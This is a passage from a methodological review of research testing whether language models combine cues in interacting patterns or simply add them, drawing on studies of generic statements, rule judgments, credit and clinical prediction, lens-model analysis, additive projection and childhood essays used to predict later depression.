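They also removed the internal direction associated with one identity while the model was answering. In the clearest case, removing the gender direction from Mistral-7B cut the share of films associated with gender by 0.17 and hardly changed the share associated with race. But in Qwen3-8B, removing the race direction also reduced the share of films associated with age. The two contributions can therefore be separated in some models but not in others.

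### Generic statements and a human interaction

The studies of identity cues had no human judgments to compare with the models' answers. Research on generic statements does. People accept "Lions have manes" but reject "Lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes. Their judgments depend partly on prevalence, meaning how common the property is in the group, and partly on cue validity, meaning how strongly the property suggests that something belongs to the group. In 2022 Ryu, Yang and Park fitted a formula to people's ratings of statements that describe a feature:

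A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01PC

Here A is acceptability and C is cue validity, both from −3 to 3, and P is prevalence from 0 to 100. An extra point of cue validity adds 1.16 to acceptability when prevalence is 0 but only 0.16 when prevalence is 100. This is why "Mosquitoes carry malaria" is acceptable even though few mosquitoes do.

In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether twelve language models combine the two cues in the same way. They used 64 statements from the human study and 582 from a collection of naturally occurring statements. Each model rated acceptability, prevalence and cue validity in separate prompts. They then fitted the formula in four ways, using either the model's own ratings of the two cues or less noisy averages from people or other models.

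Of the 48 estimates of the interaction, 43 had the same sign as the human estimate, and 14 of those were statistically significant. None was significant in the opposite direction. Each model contributes four estimates, so they aren't independent, but such a consistent direction is hard to attribute to noise. Averaging the cue ratings strengthened the interaction in five of the six smallest models, which suggests that noisy ratings had hidden part of it.

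The interaction is weak, however. Abassy and colleagues added it to a formula with prevalence and cue validity, then predicted each model's ratings for statements not used in fitting. Adding it improved predictions for one of the twelve models on the first set of statements and three on the second. It never explained more than an extra 2% of the variance in the models' ratings, compared with an extra 3% for people.

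Some of the interaction may also come from the rating scale. A statement already rated near the maximum can't gain much from a second favourable cue. On the naturally occurring statements, four models showed a significant interaction when the researchers used each model's own cue ratings, but only one did after they allowed for the ceiling of the scale.

### Comparing models with people on rules and survey questions

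An act can breach a rule's wording, its purpose, both, or neither, so rules suit the four-version test. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, used rules such as a restaurant's ban on dogs, introduced to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers. One customer brings a noisy dog, another a quiet service dog, a third a squawking parrot, and a fourth only a friend. The contrast is positive if an act must breach both wording and purpose to break the rule, and negative if either breach is enough.

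In the first of five experiments, 115 people and four models judged whether the person in each story broke a rule. The rule's wording and purpose each clearly affected every model's judgments. Some stories were written after the models' training data ended, so the models can't have memorized people's answers to them. Both people and models gave the wording somewhat less weight in these stories than in the older ones.

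This shows that the models use both cues, but not how much they combine them configurally. Nunes and colleagues report that every remaining term in their pooled analysis was statistically significant, which includes the interaction between wording and purpose, but they don't report its size. With 3,840 answers from each of three models and 2,784 from the fourth, even a trivial interaction could be significant. In the human data, for example, the interaction between wording and the story's novelty was significant but explained only 0.07% of the variance.

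Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, compared eleven language models with about 500 people on each of four survey tasks. In one, respondents acted as employers deciding whether to hire applicants whose gender, race, education and politics varied. The researchers fitted a separate weight for each value of each attribute but included no interaction terms, so they did not test for configural cue use.

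Even so, the models' ratings differed greatly from people's. When asked how socially close they could imagine being to someone, people lowered their ratings more for unemployment than for anything else, but one large Llama model rated unemployed people the highest. A model can therefore differ sharply from people without using any pattern that people don't use.

Weeber and colleagues suspect that explicit mentions of marginalized groups trigger socially desirable answers that the models learned in later training. If so, some of the interactions Rahul and colleagues found between stated labels may reflect how models respond to such labels. The same models might combine the details of an ordinary life story differently.

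### How well a linear formula reproduces a model's choices

Researchers can also do what Hoffman did with clinicians and fit an additive formula to a language model's decisions. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) gave five language models 1,000 historical credit applications, each described by 20 cues such as the size of the loan and the applicant's employment. They analyzed 600 of these, half of which the historical records classed as good risks. They tested how well an additive formula predicted each model's decisions on applications not used to fit the formula.

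| Model | AUC for predicting its decisions | Agreement with records | Classed as good risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.907 | 53.5% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.930 | 48.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.944 | 44.2% | 50.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.939 | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.930 | 52.5% | 5.5% |

The formula reproduces the models' decisions much better than it does the historical ones, for which its AUC was 0.776. But the models' decisions agreed with the records about as often as coin flips would.

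These high AUCs don't rule out interactions, since the sum in the earlier both-cues example had an AUC of 1. Weller and Barkett also gave the models a list of coded facts, which omits most of the context that might change what a fact means in a story.

They applied the same approach to 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, coding each for 45 yes-or-no features. They fitted formulas to the court's decisions and to those of ten models, then compared the court's weights with each model's. The cosine similarity between the weights, which is 1 when they are in the same proportions and −1 when they are exactly opposite, ranged from −0.21 to 0.84. Such formulas can thus reveal large disagreements between judges even though they assume that every judge combines cues additively.

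Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models questions such as which of two rivers is longer. They also asked the models for the length of each river. The models' choices often contradicted their own figures, even when comparing those figures would have given the right answer.

The researchers then predicted the models' choices with a logistic regression based on three surface cues: which item was more popular, which was more closely associated with words such as "longest", and which came first in the question. For the smallest models, the regression predicted the choices better than the models' own figures did. For larger models, the figures predicted them better, though the regression remained competitive.

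The largest models, with about 32 billion parameters, relied on their figures more when those figures were accurate, but the smaller models did not. The larger models' behavior resembles the flu task, in which one cue indicates how much to trust another. Fixed weights on the surface cues can't represent this kind of dependence. But this isn't a controlled test of an interaction, because the items whose figures a model recalls accurately may differ from the others in many ways.

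### Whether an explanation shows that the model used a pattern

A language model's explanation of its judgment doesn't by itself show that it combined cues configurally. The model might write that the man's short sleep is worrying because he has also been spending recklessly, but a model that simply added the two cues could write the same sentence. The contrast depends on four versions of a case, and the explanation describes only one. To test the explanation, a researcher has to remove the spending and see whether short sleep now matters less. People's explanations need the same kind of check, as Hoffman's counselling psychologist showed.

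Abassy and colleagues came close to such a test. They asked six models to explain their reasoning before rating generic statements, then compared the words in 1,510 explanations that led to different ratings. Explanations that ended in acceptance often described the statement as factually correct, while those that ended in rejection often described it as inaccurate or as claiming too much. The researchers then had all twelve models rate each statement on factual accuracy and on overclaiming, and checked whether these ratings predicted acceptability.

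Factual accuracy was the strongest predictor in almost every model. Overclaiming mattered less, and in several models it added nothing once the formula included accuracy. The researchers also shifted the internal states of the six models along the direction associated with each factor. Shifting them toward "factually correct" raised acceptability in all six, and shifting them toward "claims too much" lowered it. The explanations therefore cited factors that do affect the ratings, but exaggerated the importance of one of them for some models. The test covered general tendencies across many explanations and single factors, not interactions between factors.

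Writing an explanation can also change the judgment. When Lehmann and colleagues let models reason in writing before comparing two items, the models' choices agreed more consistently with their own figures. An explanation written before the answer may therefore be part of how the model reaches it, but it doesn't show how the model decides when it answers directly. If a model picks a river because it came first in the question and afterwards cites the river's length, the explanation is wrong about the cause even if the length is correct.

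Other experiments tested whether models follow a policy described to them in words. Weller and Barkett told models which cues the court or the bank had weighted heavily. On the court cases, this raised the similarity between GPT-5.4-nano's weights and the court's by 0.91. On the credit applications, no model's similarity to the bank rose above 0.21. When they told Grok 4.1 Fast how its weighting differed from the bank's and asked it to correct itself, the share of applicants it classed as good risks rose from 37.5% to 99.5%. Yan and colleagues told models to ignore demographics, but this had little effect on the film recommendations and sometimes moved them in the wrong direction.

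These results make it risky to infer a model's cue weights from its own descriptions of them, and an interaction is harder to verify than a weight. None of these experiments directly tested explanations that cite a pattern. Such a test would collect these explanations, work out what ratings each one implies for the other three versions of the case, and compare those with the model's actual ratings.

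## Telling better reading from better combining

A language model can predict more accurately than an actuarial formula (one fitted to past cases with known outcomes) without combining cues any better. It may find cues in a text that nobody coded for the formula, or measure the same cues more accurately. A gain is configural only if it comes from how the model combines cues, such as by using a valid interaction. Comparing accuracy alone can't show which kind of advantage the model had.

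Better measurement alone can produce a large gain. Suppose people's true level of social support correlates 0.5 with some outcome, and a formula uses a questionnaire that measures support with a reliability of 0.5. The questionnaire score then correlates 0.5 × √0.5, or about 0.35, with the outcome. If a language model can rate support from people's own accounts with a reliability of 0.8, its ratings correlate 0.5 × √0.8, or about 0.45. None of this gain comes from combining cues, since there is only one, and it is more than twice the gain Ganzach got by adding scatter to the five-scale sum.

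Whether a judge is reading or combining also depends on what counts as a cue. When a judge discounts the short sleep of the man who sleeps four hours a night and has a newborn, the judge is using an interaction if the cues are "sleeps four hours" and "has a newborn". If the cue is "needs unusually little sleep", the same judge has just read the description correctly, because that cue doesn't apply to the man. A researcher therefore has to fix the list of cues before asking whether a model combines them configurally.

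### Giving both the same coded cues

The most direct way to rule out better reading is to give the language model and the formula the same coded cues. The model then can't find a new cue or measure an existing one more accurately.

In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with intensive care patients who had bleeding in the brain. The 18 cues included pupil size, muscle power and diabetes, and the outcome was death in hospital. They trained the comparison model, XGBoost, which is an ensemble of decision trees, on 1,016 patients. XGBoost and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant then estimated the risk of death for 435 other patients, of whom 86 died.

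| Method | AUC | Accuracy with a cutoff of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.913 | 88% |
| GPT, zero-shot | 0.874 | 64% |
| GPT, reasoning in writing first | 0.868 | 70% |
| GPT, example cases and written reasoning | 0.864 | 72% |
| GPT, example cases | 0.861 | 50% |

GPT ranked the patients fairly well but gave probabilities of death that were much too high. Predicting survival for everyone would have been 80% accurate, which is better than GPT did with any prompt at this cutoff. GPT's best cutoffs were between 0.74 and 0.88, compared with 0.16 for XGBoost. The example cases were all patients who had died, which may be why adding them to the zero-shot prompt cut accuracy from 64% to 50%, though they didn't lower accuracy when GPT also reasoned in writing. None of this concerns how GPT combined the cues, so AUC, which doesn't depend on the cutoff, is the fairer measure.

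The remaining gap in AUC doesn't show whether GPT used cue interactions either, because XGBoost can use them too. The ratings weren't independent, since the researchers submitted all 435 patients in a single file for each prompt.

Logistic regression is a better comparison for this purpose, because it only adds up weighted cues. *LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data* (2026) reports that logistic regression identified heart disease with 84.1% accuracy, while zero-shot accuracy was 66.7% for a GPT model and 60.0% for Google's Gemini. But the language models judged only 30 patients, so each of their accuracy figures has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. The regression must have been tested on a different set of patients, because no whole number out of 30 gives 84.1%.

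Fifteen of the 30 patients had heart disease. The published precision and recall imply that each language model caught 14 of them, but that GPT also flagged nine of the 15 healthy patients and Gemini flagged 11. As in the intensive care study, the models overestimated risk, which could explain much of their poor accuracy even if they ranked the patients well.

Other results support the same conclusion. In *GLoC-EHR* (2026), two zero-shot models read hospital records written out as text, and both predicted outcomes far less accurately than every trained model. Having them reason in writing first lowered their AUC further. One had only 1.7 billion weights and the other was Llama-3.3-70B, so both are well behind today's leading models. Outside medicine, the language models did about as well as coin flips on Weller and Barkett's credit applications.

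These comparisons favour the trained formulas, which have learned from cases with known outcomes. One way to reduce this advantage is to train the formulas on very few cases. Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, note that language models have outperformed conventional methods on tables of data when the training set is small. In *ClinicRealm*, by Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), GPT-4o predicted deaths from hospital records with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the best conventional model trained on ten cases. But GPT-4o needed in-context learning, which normally means worked examples in the prompt, to beat that model. With a similar prompt that lacked it, GPT-4o's AUC was 0.76.

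The wording of the cues can also affect the result, because someone has to turn each coded record into text. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) compares five zero-shot language models with a pretrained tabular model given 16 labelled cases, and tests the language models with five ways of writing out the records.

Beating a linear model on identical cues would not show that a language model had made a configural gain, because it may only be weighting the individual cues better. A model trained on medical textbooks has learned that fixed pupils are a bad sign, while a regression fitted to ten patients may get even the direction of that effect wrong.

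Researchers could separate the two explanations with a large set of cases with known outcomes. They would fit an additive formula that allows each cue a curved effect, then test whether adding the language model's rating as another cue improves predictions on new cases. The rating contains no information beyond the coded cues, and with enough data the formula already captures everything each cue contributes by itself, so any improvement would have to come from interactions.

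### When the same model reads prose

Zhu and colleagues also show how much a model's accuracy depends on what it reads. They gave GPT-5 coded hospital records, clinicians' notes, or both, and measured its AUC for two outcomes.

| Outcome | Coded records | Notes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

The figures for deaths are hard to interpret because the notes were discharge summaries, written once the outcome was known. The readmission figures don't have this problem, and GPT-5 still did much better with the notes. The most likely reason is that clinicians write down facts that the coded records omit, although GPT-5 may also combine facts better when they are in connected prose.

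Adding the coded records to the notes made GPT-5 less accurate. A judge who combined cues well would be at least as accurate with both sources as with one, because she could ignore anything that didn't help. Zhu and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on the format of the records and on whether the records came before or after the notes. So GPT-5's advantage with notes is poor evidence that it is good at combining information.

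In another of their comparisons, the models predicted deaths from notes written in the first 24 hours of a hospital stay. DeepSeek-R1, a language model with published weights, reached an AUC of 0.91 zero-shot. GatorTron, a smaller model trained on clinical text and fine-tuned for the task, reached 0.88. Both models had the same notes, but the AUCs don't show whether DeepSeek-R1 found more cues in them or measured, weighted or combined the cues better.

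### Extracting the cues and adding them up

Another approach uses the same language model to rate the cues and to make the overall judgment. For each story, the researcher asks the model for a separate rating of each cue, such as how much support the author has or how severe their money problems are. The researcher then uses stories with known outcomes to fit a weight for each cue, and compares the weighted sum of the ratings with the model's overall judgment on new stories. Because the same model reads the same text both times, reading skill should be about equal in the two predictions.

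The Hodgkin's disease study is a human precedent, since a regression on the pathologists' coded features predicted survival when their overall ratings didn't.

If the overall judgment predicts better than the sum, the researcher's list may have left out a cue that the model used. The researcher can also make the opposite error and overlook an interaction, because the model rates each cue with the whole story in view. It may rate the new father's lack of sleep as mild because the story mentions the baby. That rating already includes the interaction, so the researcher wrongly credits the weighted sum for it. Showing the model one sentence at a time could prevent this, but then the model can't use context that it needs to understand the sentence.

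The sum also has an unfair advantage if its weights are fitted to known outcomes and the overall judgment is zero-shot. Weighting the cues equally would reduce this advantage. Another way to reduce it is to fit one formula to the extracted cues alone and a second to the cues plus the overall judgment, then compare the two on new cases.

Two studies of medical records come close to this design. *Predicting Post-Traumatic Epilepsy from Clinical Records using Large Language Model Embeddings* (2026) tested ways to predict which patients would develop epilepsy after a head injury. Classifiers trained on embeddings of the patients' records, which are lists of numbers that a network produces to represent a text, predicted epilepsy much better than zero-shot prompting did. So the records contained useful information that the zero-shot judgments made poor use of.

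But this comparison doesn't test whether a pattern of cues predicts better than their sum, because an embedding has no list of named cues, and the network may have already combined facts from the record in producing it. Compared with the coded features, embeddings also helped a support vector machine (a method that separates two classes with a boundary) much more than they helped XGBoost. The study attributes this to XGBoost's ability to handle missing values and mixed types of data. Part of the language model's apparent advantage in reading may therefore come from making up for a classifier that handles tables badly.

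In *FeatEHR-LLM* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash writes short programs that calculate features from hospital records, and an ensemble of decision trees learns from known outcomes how to combine them. This division of labour fits Dawes's conclusion that experts are better at choosing and coding cues than at combining them. The study compares this arrangement with zero-shot judgment on three datasets. The comparison is a flawed test of combining, because some of the programs use several variables at once and the decision trees can add interactions of their own. To fix this, researchers would have to restrict each program to a single cue and add up the results.

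### Fitting a linear model to the model's judgments

Goldberg replaced judges with linear models of their own ratings, and researchers can do the same with a language model. They fit a linear formula to its judgments of many cases, then check whether the formula or the language model predicts outcomes better. The formula keeps the weight that the language model gives each cue, so poor weights make both sets of predictions worse.

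The comparison is in one way more informative for language models than for people. A linear model of a clinician's judgments often predicts better than she does because it removes random error. A language model at a temperature of zero has little random error to remove, and researchers can average out most effects of wording. If a linear model of the averaged judgments still predicts better than the judgments themselves, whatever it leaves out was probably making them less accurate.

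If the language model predicts better than the linear formula, it may have used a valid interaction between cues. With text, it may easily have used a cue missing from the formula instead, because no researcher's list of cues covers everything in a story.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) applied the lens model equation to two kinds of judgment by language models with 4 to 12 billion weights. In one, the models judged whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI. Students wrote 61 of the 300 messages, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote the rest. Laubrock measured 34 cues in each message, including sentence length, readability, and features that students named as typical of AI.

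The other task used 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels. Guests wrote half of them, and paid writers who had never stayed at the hotels wrote the other half. Here the 15 cues included the length of the review and how often it used first-person pronouns.

Laubrock compared the models' answers with the scores of linear classifiers fitted to the models' internal states. Re is the correlation between the truth and the best weighted sum of the cues. G measures how closely a judge's weighting of the cues matches the best weighting.

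| | Chat messages | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cues | 34 | 15 |
| Re | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Re on texts not used for fitting | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| G, models' answers | −0.61 to 0.37 | 0.15 to 0.83 |
| G, classifiers on internal states | 0.69 to 0.78 | 0.97 to 0.99 |

On the chat messages, most of the assistant-trained models used the cues backwards. They took long words, adjectives and low readability as signs of AI, but in this collection the students used more long words and adjectives than the AIs did. Alibaba's Qwen3 had the lowest G, −0.61. Multiplying that by the Re of 0.40 gives a rough accuracy of −0.24 for a linear model of Qwen3's answers. A linear model removes a judge's inconsistencies, but this doesn't help if the judge weights the cues in the wrong direction.

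Laubrock trained the classifiers on the correct answers, so they were bound to weight the cues well and get high values of G. These values show that the models' internal states contained information about the cues, but not that the models used it in their answers.

Laubrock's figures for the reviews also allow a rough comparison between the accuracy of two language models' answers and that of linear models of those answers. In the table below, the linear model's accuracy is G times Re. The accuracy of the answers is Laubrock's measure of how well they separated the two kinds of review, converted to a correlation by assuming that the scores follow bell curves. Gemma is a family of models from Google.

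| Model | Answers | Linear model of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B before assistant training | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 4B after | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3 8B before assistant training | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 8B after | 0.24 | 0.30 |

The linear model outperforms the language models in every row, but this may not be because the language models used bad patterns. Before assistant training, they tended to judge positive reviews as genuine and negative ones as fake, although half of each were genuine. This tendency accounted for 41% to 90% of the variance in their answers. Laubrock had adjusted the cues so that they carried no information about whether a review was positive, so a linear model built from them could not make the same mistake. A linear model can therefore also beat a judge because the researcher left out an invalid cue that the judge used.

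C, the correlation between what the two linear formulas miss, would be the most relevant figure for configural gain. Laubrock defines C and lists it among the components calculated, but the appendix with the lens-model results doesn't report it. The appendix also omits Rs, which readers would need to calculate C from the other figures.

Even a positive C would have been hard to interpret here, because the cues leave out so much. Under the same bell-curve assumption, an Re of 0.56 on the hotel reviews corresponds to an AUC of about 0.83, while a classifier using only word frequencies reached about 0.96. A model could therefore have had a high C because it responded to ordinary words that weren't among the 15 cues.

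Both of Laubrock's criteria concern where a text came from, not its author's life, health or personality. The study shows that language models can weight cues badly even when their internal states contain enough information to do better. It does not show whether they weight the cues in a life story any better.

### Taking away the context

A bag-of-words model adds up weights for the words in a text, so it can't use their order or let one word change the effect of another. Comparing it with a language model gives both methods the same text but lets them use it differently. On Laubrock's hotel reviews, linear classifiers on the language models' internal states had AUCs between 0.96 and 0.98, only slightly above the word-frequency classifier's 0.96. Adding up words captured almost all the usable information about whether a review was genuine. The language models' own answers had AUCs between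 0.50 and 0.73.

A language model that beats a bag-of-words model by a wide margin may be combining cues better, but it may also be measuring each cue better. A language model has learned that "exhausted" and "worn out" mean nearly the same thing, while a bag-of-words model has to estimate a separate weight for each word from the labelled cases. The language model can therefore measure tiredness better without using any context.

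Even when context helps, it may only help the model read a single cue. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, compared two networks on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a small pretrained transformer, classed it as positive with 98.2% confidence. A simpler network, trained from scratch on movie reviews, classed it as negative with 97.6% confidence. Janizek and colleagues also measured how much each word changed the effect of the others, and found that "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction in DistilBERT, although "bad" is a negative word.

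This is an interaction between words, but a psychologist would probably code the phrase as one cue, a mildly favourable opinion. Understanding negation is part of reading, and it doesn't show that a model can relate a remark about childhood to a remark about work three pages later.

An interaction between words can also just mean that they repeat the same evidence. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) gives the example of a review that calls a movie both "bad" and "awful". Each word lowers the predicted rating, but the second adds little once the first is there, so the interaction contrast is positive even though both words are negative. Tsang and colleagues calculate the contrast twice, once with the rest of the text in place and once with it blanked out, and average the squares of the results. Like the contrast itself, their method doesn't use outcomes,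 so it can't measure a gain in accuracy.

Researchers can also keep the same language model and shuffle the words of each story. If the model's predictions get worse, word order must have mattered. This test removes the differences in vocabulary and training that complicate the comparison with a bag-of-words model. But shuffling destroys both phrases such as "not bad" and connections between distant facts. Shuffled stories are also unlike almost anything in the model's training, so the model may do badly simply because the input is strange.

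If the model rated each sentence separately and the ratings were then added up, phrases within a sentence would stay intact. Any advantage the model still gained from reading the whole story would have to come from connections between sentences, though some of these would be as simple as knowing who "she" refers to.

### Additive projection

A further weakness of comparing two different models is that one may beat the other because its developers tuned it more carefully, tried more versions, or were lucky with the random numbers that training starts from. To avoid this problem, *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (Hessel and Lee, 2020) compares a model with an additive version of itself. Hessel and Lee designed the method for models that classify a text together with an image, such as a social media post and its photograph.

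The researcher first runs the model on every possible pairing of the texts and images in the test set, including texts with images that don't belong to them. The next step is to average each text's scores over all the images, each image's scores over all the texts, and all the scores together. The additive prediction for a pair is then:

additive prediction = text's average + image's average − overall average

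The table shows made-up predictions for two texts and two images.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Text 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.475 |

For text 1 with image 1, the additive prediction is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.475 = 0.125. For text 2 with image 2, it is 0.65 + 0.65 − 0.475 = 0.825. The other two pairings both get 0.3 + 0.65 − 0.475 = 0.475. Image 2 adds 0.35 to the additive prediction for either text, while in the original predictions it added 0.2 for text 1 and 0.5 for text 2. Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive predictions have a smaller squared error from the original ones over all the pairings.

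Finally, the researcher scores both sets of predictions against the actual outcomes, using only pairs that occurred. Suppose all four pairings are equally common among real posts, and the outcome occurs in 20%, 40%, 40% and 90% of them. The average squared error is then 0.183 for the original predictions and 0.188 for the additive ones, so the interaction improved accuracy slightly. If the outcome instead occurs in 12.5%, 47.5%, 47.5% and 82.5% of posts, the errors are 0.194 and 0.188, so the interaction reduced accuracy. The model's predictions are the same in both cases, so a test of configural gain needs outcomes.

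The choice of accuracy measure matters here too. Both versions rank the four pairings in the same order, so they have the same AUC, and with a cutoff of 0.5 they classify every post the same way. Hessel and Lee point out that an additive score can reproduce all but two of the 16 possible yes-or-no rules for two yes-or-no cues: "exactly one of the two" and its opposite, which is Meehl's two-item problem. With three yes-or-no features in the text and three in the image, they sampled more than five million rules at random and found none that an additive score could reproduce perfectly.

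The additive version also depends on the scale. Hessel and Lee average the model's raw scores, which for a yes-or-no outcome are log-odds. Averaging log-odds and converting back to probabilities changes the additive predictions in the example to 0.14, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.86.

The method was checked on two tasks that require interactions. On artificial data in which the answer depended on a product of text and image features, a neural network was 99.0% accurate, while its additive version was 53.8% accurate, close to guessing. On questions about pictures, designed so that neither the question nor the picture is enough alone, a transformer called LXMERT scored 70.3% and its additive version scored 40.5%.

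They then tested seven tasks based on real social media posts. For each, they compared an additive model, the best of several more flexible models, and the additive version of that best model. The table shows four of the tasks. The F1 score accounts for both false alarms and missed cases.

| Task and measure | Additive model | Best flexible model | Its additive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of an Instagram post (AUC) | 90.4 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
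| Popularity of Reddit posts (accuracy) | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| Sentiment of tweets (accuracy) | 76.1 | 80.9 | 80.7 |
| How a tweet's image relates to its text (F1) | 51.3 | 53.4 | 51.0 |

On the sentiment task, the flexible model beat the additive one by 4.8 percentage points, and the additive version of the flexible model kept all but 0.2 points of that lead. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from how the flexible model used the text and the image separately. Without the second comparison, a researcher might have credited the improvement to interactions between text and image. Only one of the seven tasks, judging how a tweet's image relates to its text, showed a noticeable gain from interactions.

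Hessel and Lee warn that these results apply to particular models and data and don't show that the tasks themselves are additive. The models may have had too few examples to learn the interactions, or may have read the text and images too poorly to find them.

Hessel and Lee suggest that the method could test for interactions between two groups of features within a single text, but their experiments all combine text with images, so applying it to personal narratives would be an extension. A researcher might divide each life story into an account of childhood and an account of the present, then have the model judge every pairing of the two. With 500 stories, this takes 250,000 judgments. The additive version would keep the model's average response to each half and remove only the interaction between them, so it would hold reading constant better than a comparison with a different model can.

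The main difficulty is that many of the combined stories would make no sense. A story might pair an only child's early years with a present in which she is caring for her sister. The model's outputs for these contradictory stories would affect the averages, and therefore the additive predictions for the real stories. Researchers could reduce the problem by pairing only compatible halves, but then Hessel and Lee's simple averages would no longer give the closest additive version, and they would have to fit it by regression.

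The result would also depend on where the researcher divided the stories. If a man mentions both his lack of sleep and his new baby in the account of the present, the additive version keeps the interaction between them. If he mentions the baby in one half and the lack of sleep in the other, the additive version removes the interaction, even if the model needed to know about the baby only to understand what the lack of sleep meant.

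## What language models add when they predict from personal narratives

In 1969, thousands of British eleven-year-olds spent half an hour at school writing about the life they imagined having at 25. They were part of the National Child Development Study, which has followed people born in England, Scotland and Wales in one week of March 1958. In *No Transformer Beats Six Covariates*, Kua, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could predict from these essays who would report symptoms of depression at 23.

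### Childhood essays and symptoms twelve years later

At 23, participants answered 24 yes-or-no questions about emotional and bodily symptoms. Kua and colleagues counted eight or more symptoms as probable depression, which indicates a need for further assessment but is not a diagnosis. Of the 7,226 people with complete records, 497 (6.9%) reached that threshold. The researchers set aside 1,446 people for testing, 99 of them above the threshold, and used the rest to fit the models.

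The baseline was a logistic regression on six covariates recorded separately from the essay. These were the child's sex, the father's social class, any psychiatric illness in the parents, a general ability test score, and two teacher ratings, one of internalising behaviour, such as withdrawal, and one of externalising behaviour, such as hostility.

The text models received only the essay. Seven were fine-tuned transformers with a little over 100 million weights each, including BERT and several related models trained on medical or mental-health text. The bag-of-words model was a logistic regression on counts of words and pairs of adjacent words, with rarer ones counted more heavily. Four larger language models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, rated the essays zero-shot.

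| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Six covariates | 0.737 |
| Best transformer (BioBERT) | 0.670 |
| Other six transformers | 0.619 to 0.669 |
| Bag of words | 0.644 |
| Zero-shot language models | 0.541 to 0.569 |

Fine-tuning depends partly on random numbers, so Kua and colleagues also trained each transformer five times on a longer schedule. The best of these 35 runs reached 0.692.

The covariates weren't a good screening test either. At the cutoff the researchers chose, the covariates flagged 211 people in the test set, only 37 of whom were above the threshold.

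The zero-shot figures count less against the models than they seem to, because each model was asked to rate the essay from 1 to 5 on optimism, positive feeling, sense of purpose and social connection, not to predict depression. The researchers then averaged the four ratings. Averaging is an additive rule, so this part of the study can't show whether the models' overall judgments would have benefited from patterns.

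Well-being ratings from Qwen2.5-32B, the largest of these models, seem to predict later symptoms about as well as human ratings do. In 2024, Julia Boehm and colleagues had people code the essays for well-being. After adjusting for the covariates, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in well-being was associated with 13% lower odds of later symptoms. The figure for Qwen's ratings was 12%, though in a different sample. An association of that size raises AUC only slightly.

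### What the essay scores contained

A text score that predicts poorly on its own could still improve predictions made from the covariates, so Kua and colleagues added each model's score to the logistic regression as a seventh cue. Adding the trained text models' scores changed the AUC by between −0.005 and +0.001. Adding the zero-shot ratings raised it by between 0.002 and 0.005, and none of these changes was statistically detectable.

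This regression measures how much the essays improve prediction beyond the covariates. It provides little evidence about configural cue use, because a model could combine the cues in an essay very well and still only recover what the teacher had already recorded. The regression also included the seventh cue only as an additive term, so it would have missed an interaction, such as a gloomy essay meaning more when the teacher had rated the child as withdrawn.

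The researchers then fitted a linear formula to each text model's scores, using the six covariates as cues. This resembles Goldberg's model of the judge, except that the text models were not given the covariates and could detect them only through traces in the essays. The formula splits each score into a part the covariates predict and a residual. The table gives the AUC of each part, averaged over five runs for the transformers.

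| Text model | Whole score | Part the covariates predict | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| MentalBERT | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.549 |
| BERT | 0.663 | 0.721 | 0.542 |
| BioBERT | 0.651 | 0.733 | 0.506 |
| Bag of words | 0.644 | 0.716 | 0.516 |

The formula was more accurate than the judge, as with Meehl's psychologists. But these formulas did better mainly because they used direct measurements of things that the text models had to infer from a short essay, whereas Goldberg's did better because they removed inconsistency.

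The residuals predicted at close to chance level. With 99 people above the threshold, a useless score would have an AUC between about 0.44 and 0.56 in 95% of test sets, and every residual's AUC falls in that range. If the transformers had found a strong pattern in the essays that was unrelated to the covariates, it should have appeared in the residuals.

### Context against word counts

The comparison with the bag-of-words model bears more directly on configural cue use, because only the transformers can use context. BioBERT scored 0.026 higher than the bag-of-words model, but it was the best of seven transformers on the test set, and two of the seven scored lower than the bag-of-words model. The seven averaged 0.650 in the main run and 0.655 over the repeated runs, so the typical advantage was about 0.01.

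Kua and colleagues also fitted linear classifiers to the embeddings of two networks that they hadn't fine-tuned. The classifiers reached AUCs of 0.586 and 0.634, compared with 0.624 for a bag-of-words model trained the same way.

Further training on the essays helped a little. The researchers trained seven transformers, some of them different from the first seven, to fill in missing words in 9,063 of the essays, without outcome data. Average AUCs rose to between 0.670 and 0.687, though none of the gains survived correction for multiple testing. The covariates then accounted for 58% of the variance in BERT's scores, up from 34%, while predictions from the residual stayed near chance. So BERT mostly became better at recovering from the essays what the covariates already measured.

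Context made more difference when the researchers predicted four of the covariates from the essays. In the next table, low ability means a score in the bottom third on the ability test, and high behaviour scores are roughly the top tenth. The last column shows how well the other five covariates predicted each of the four.

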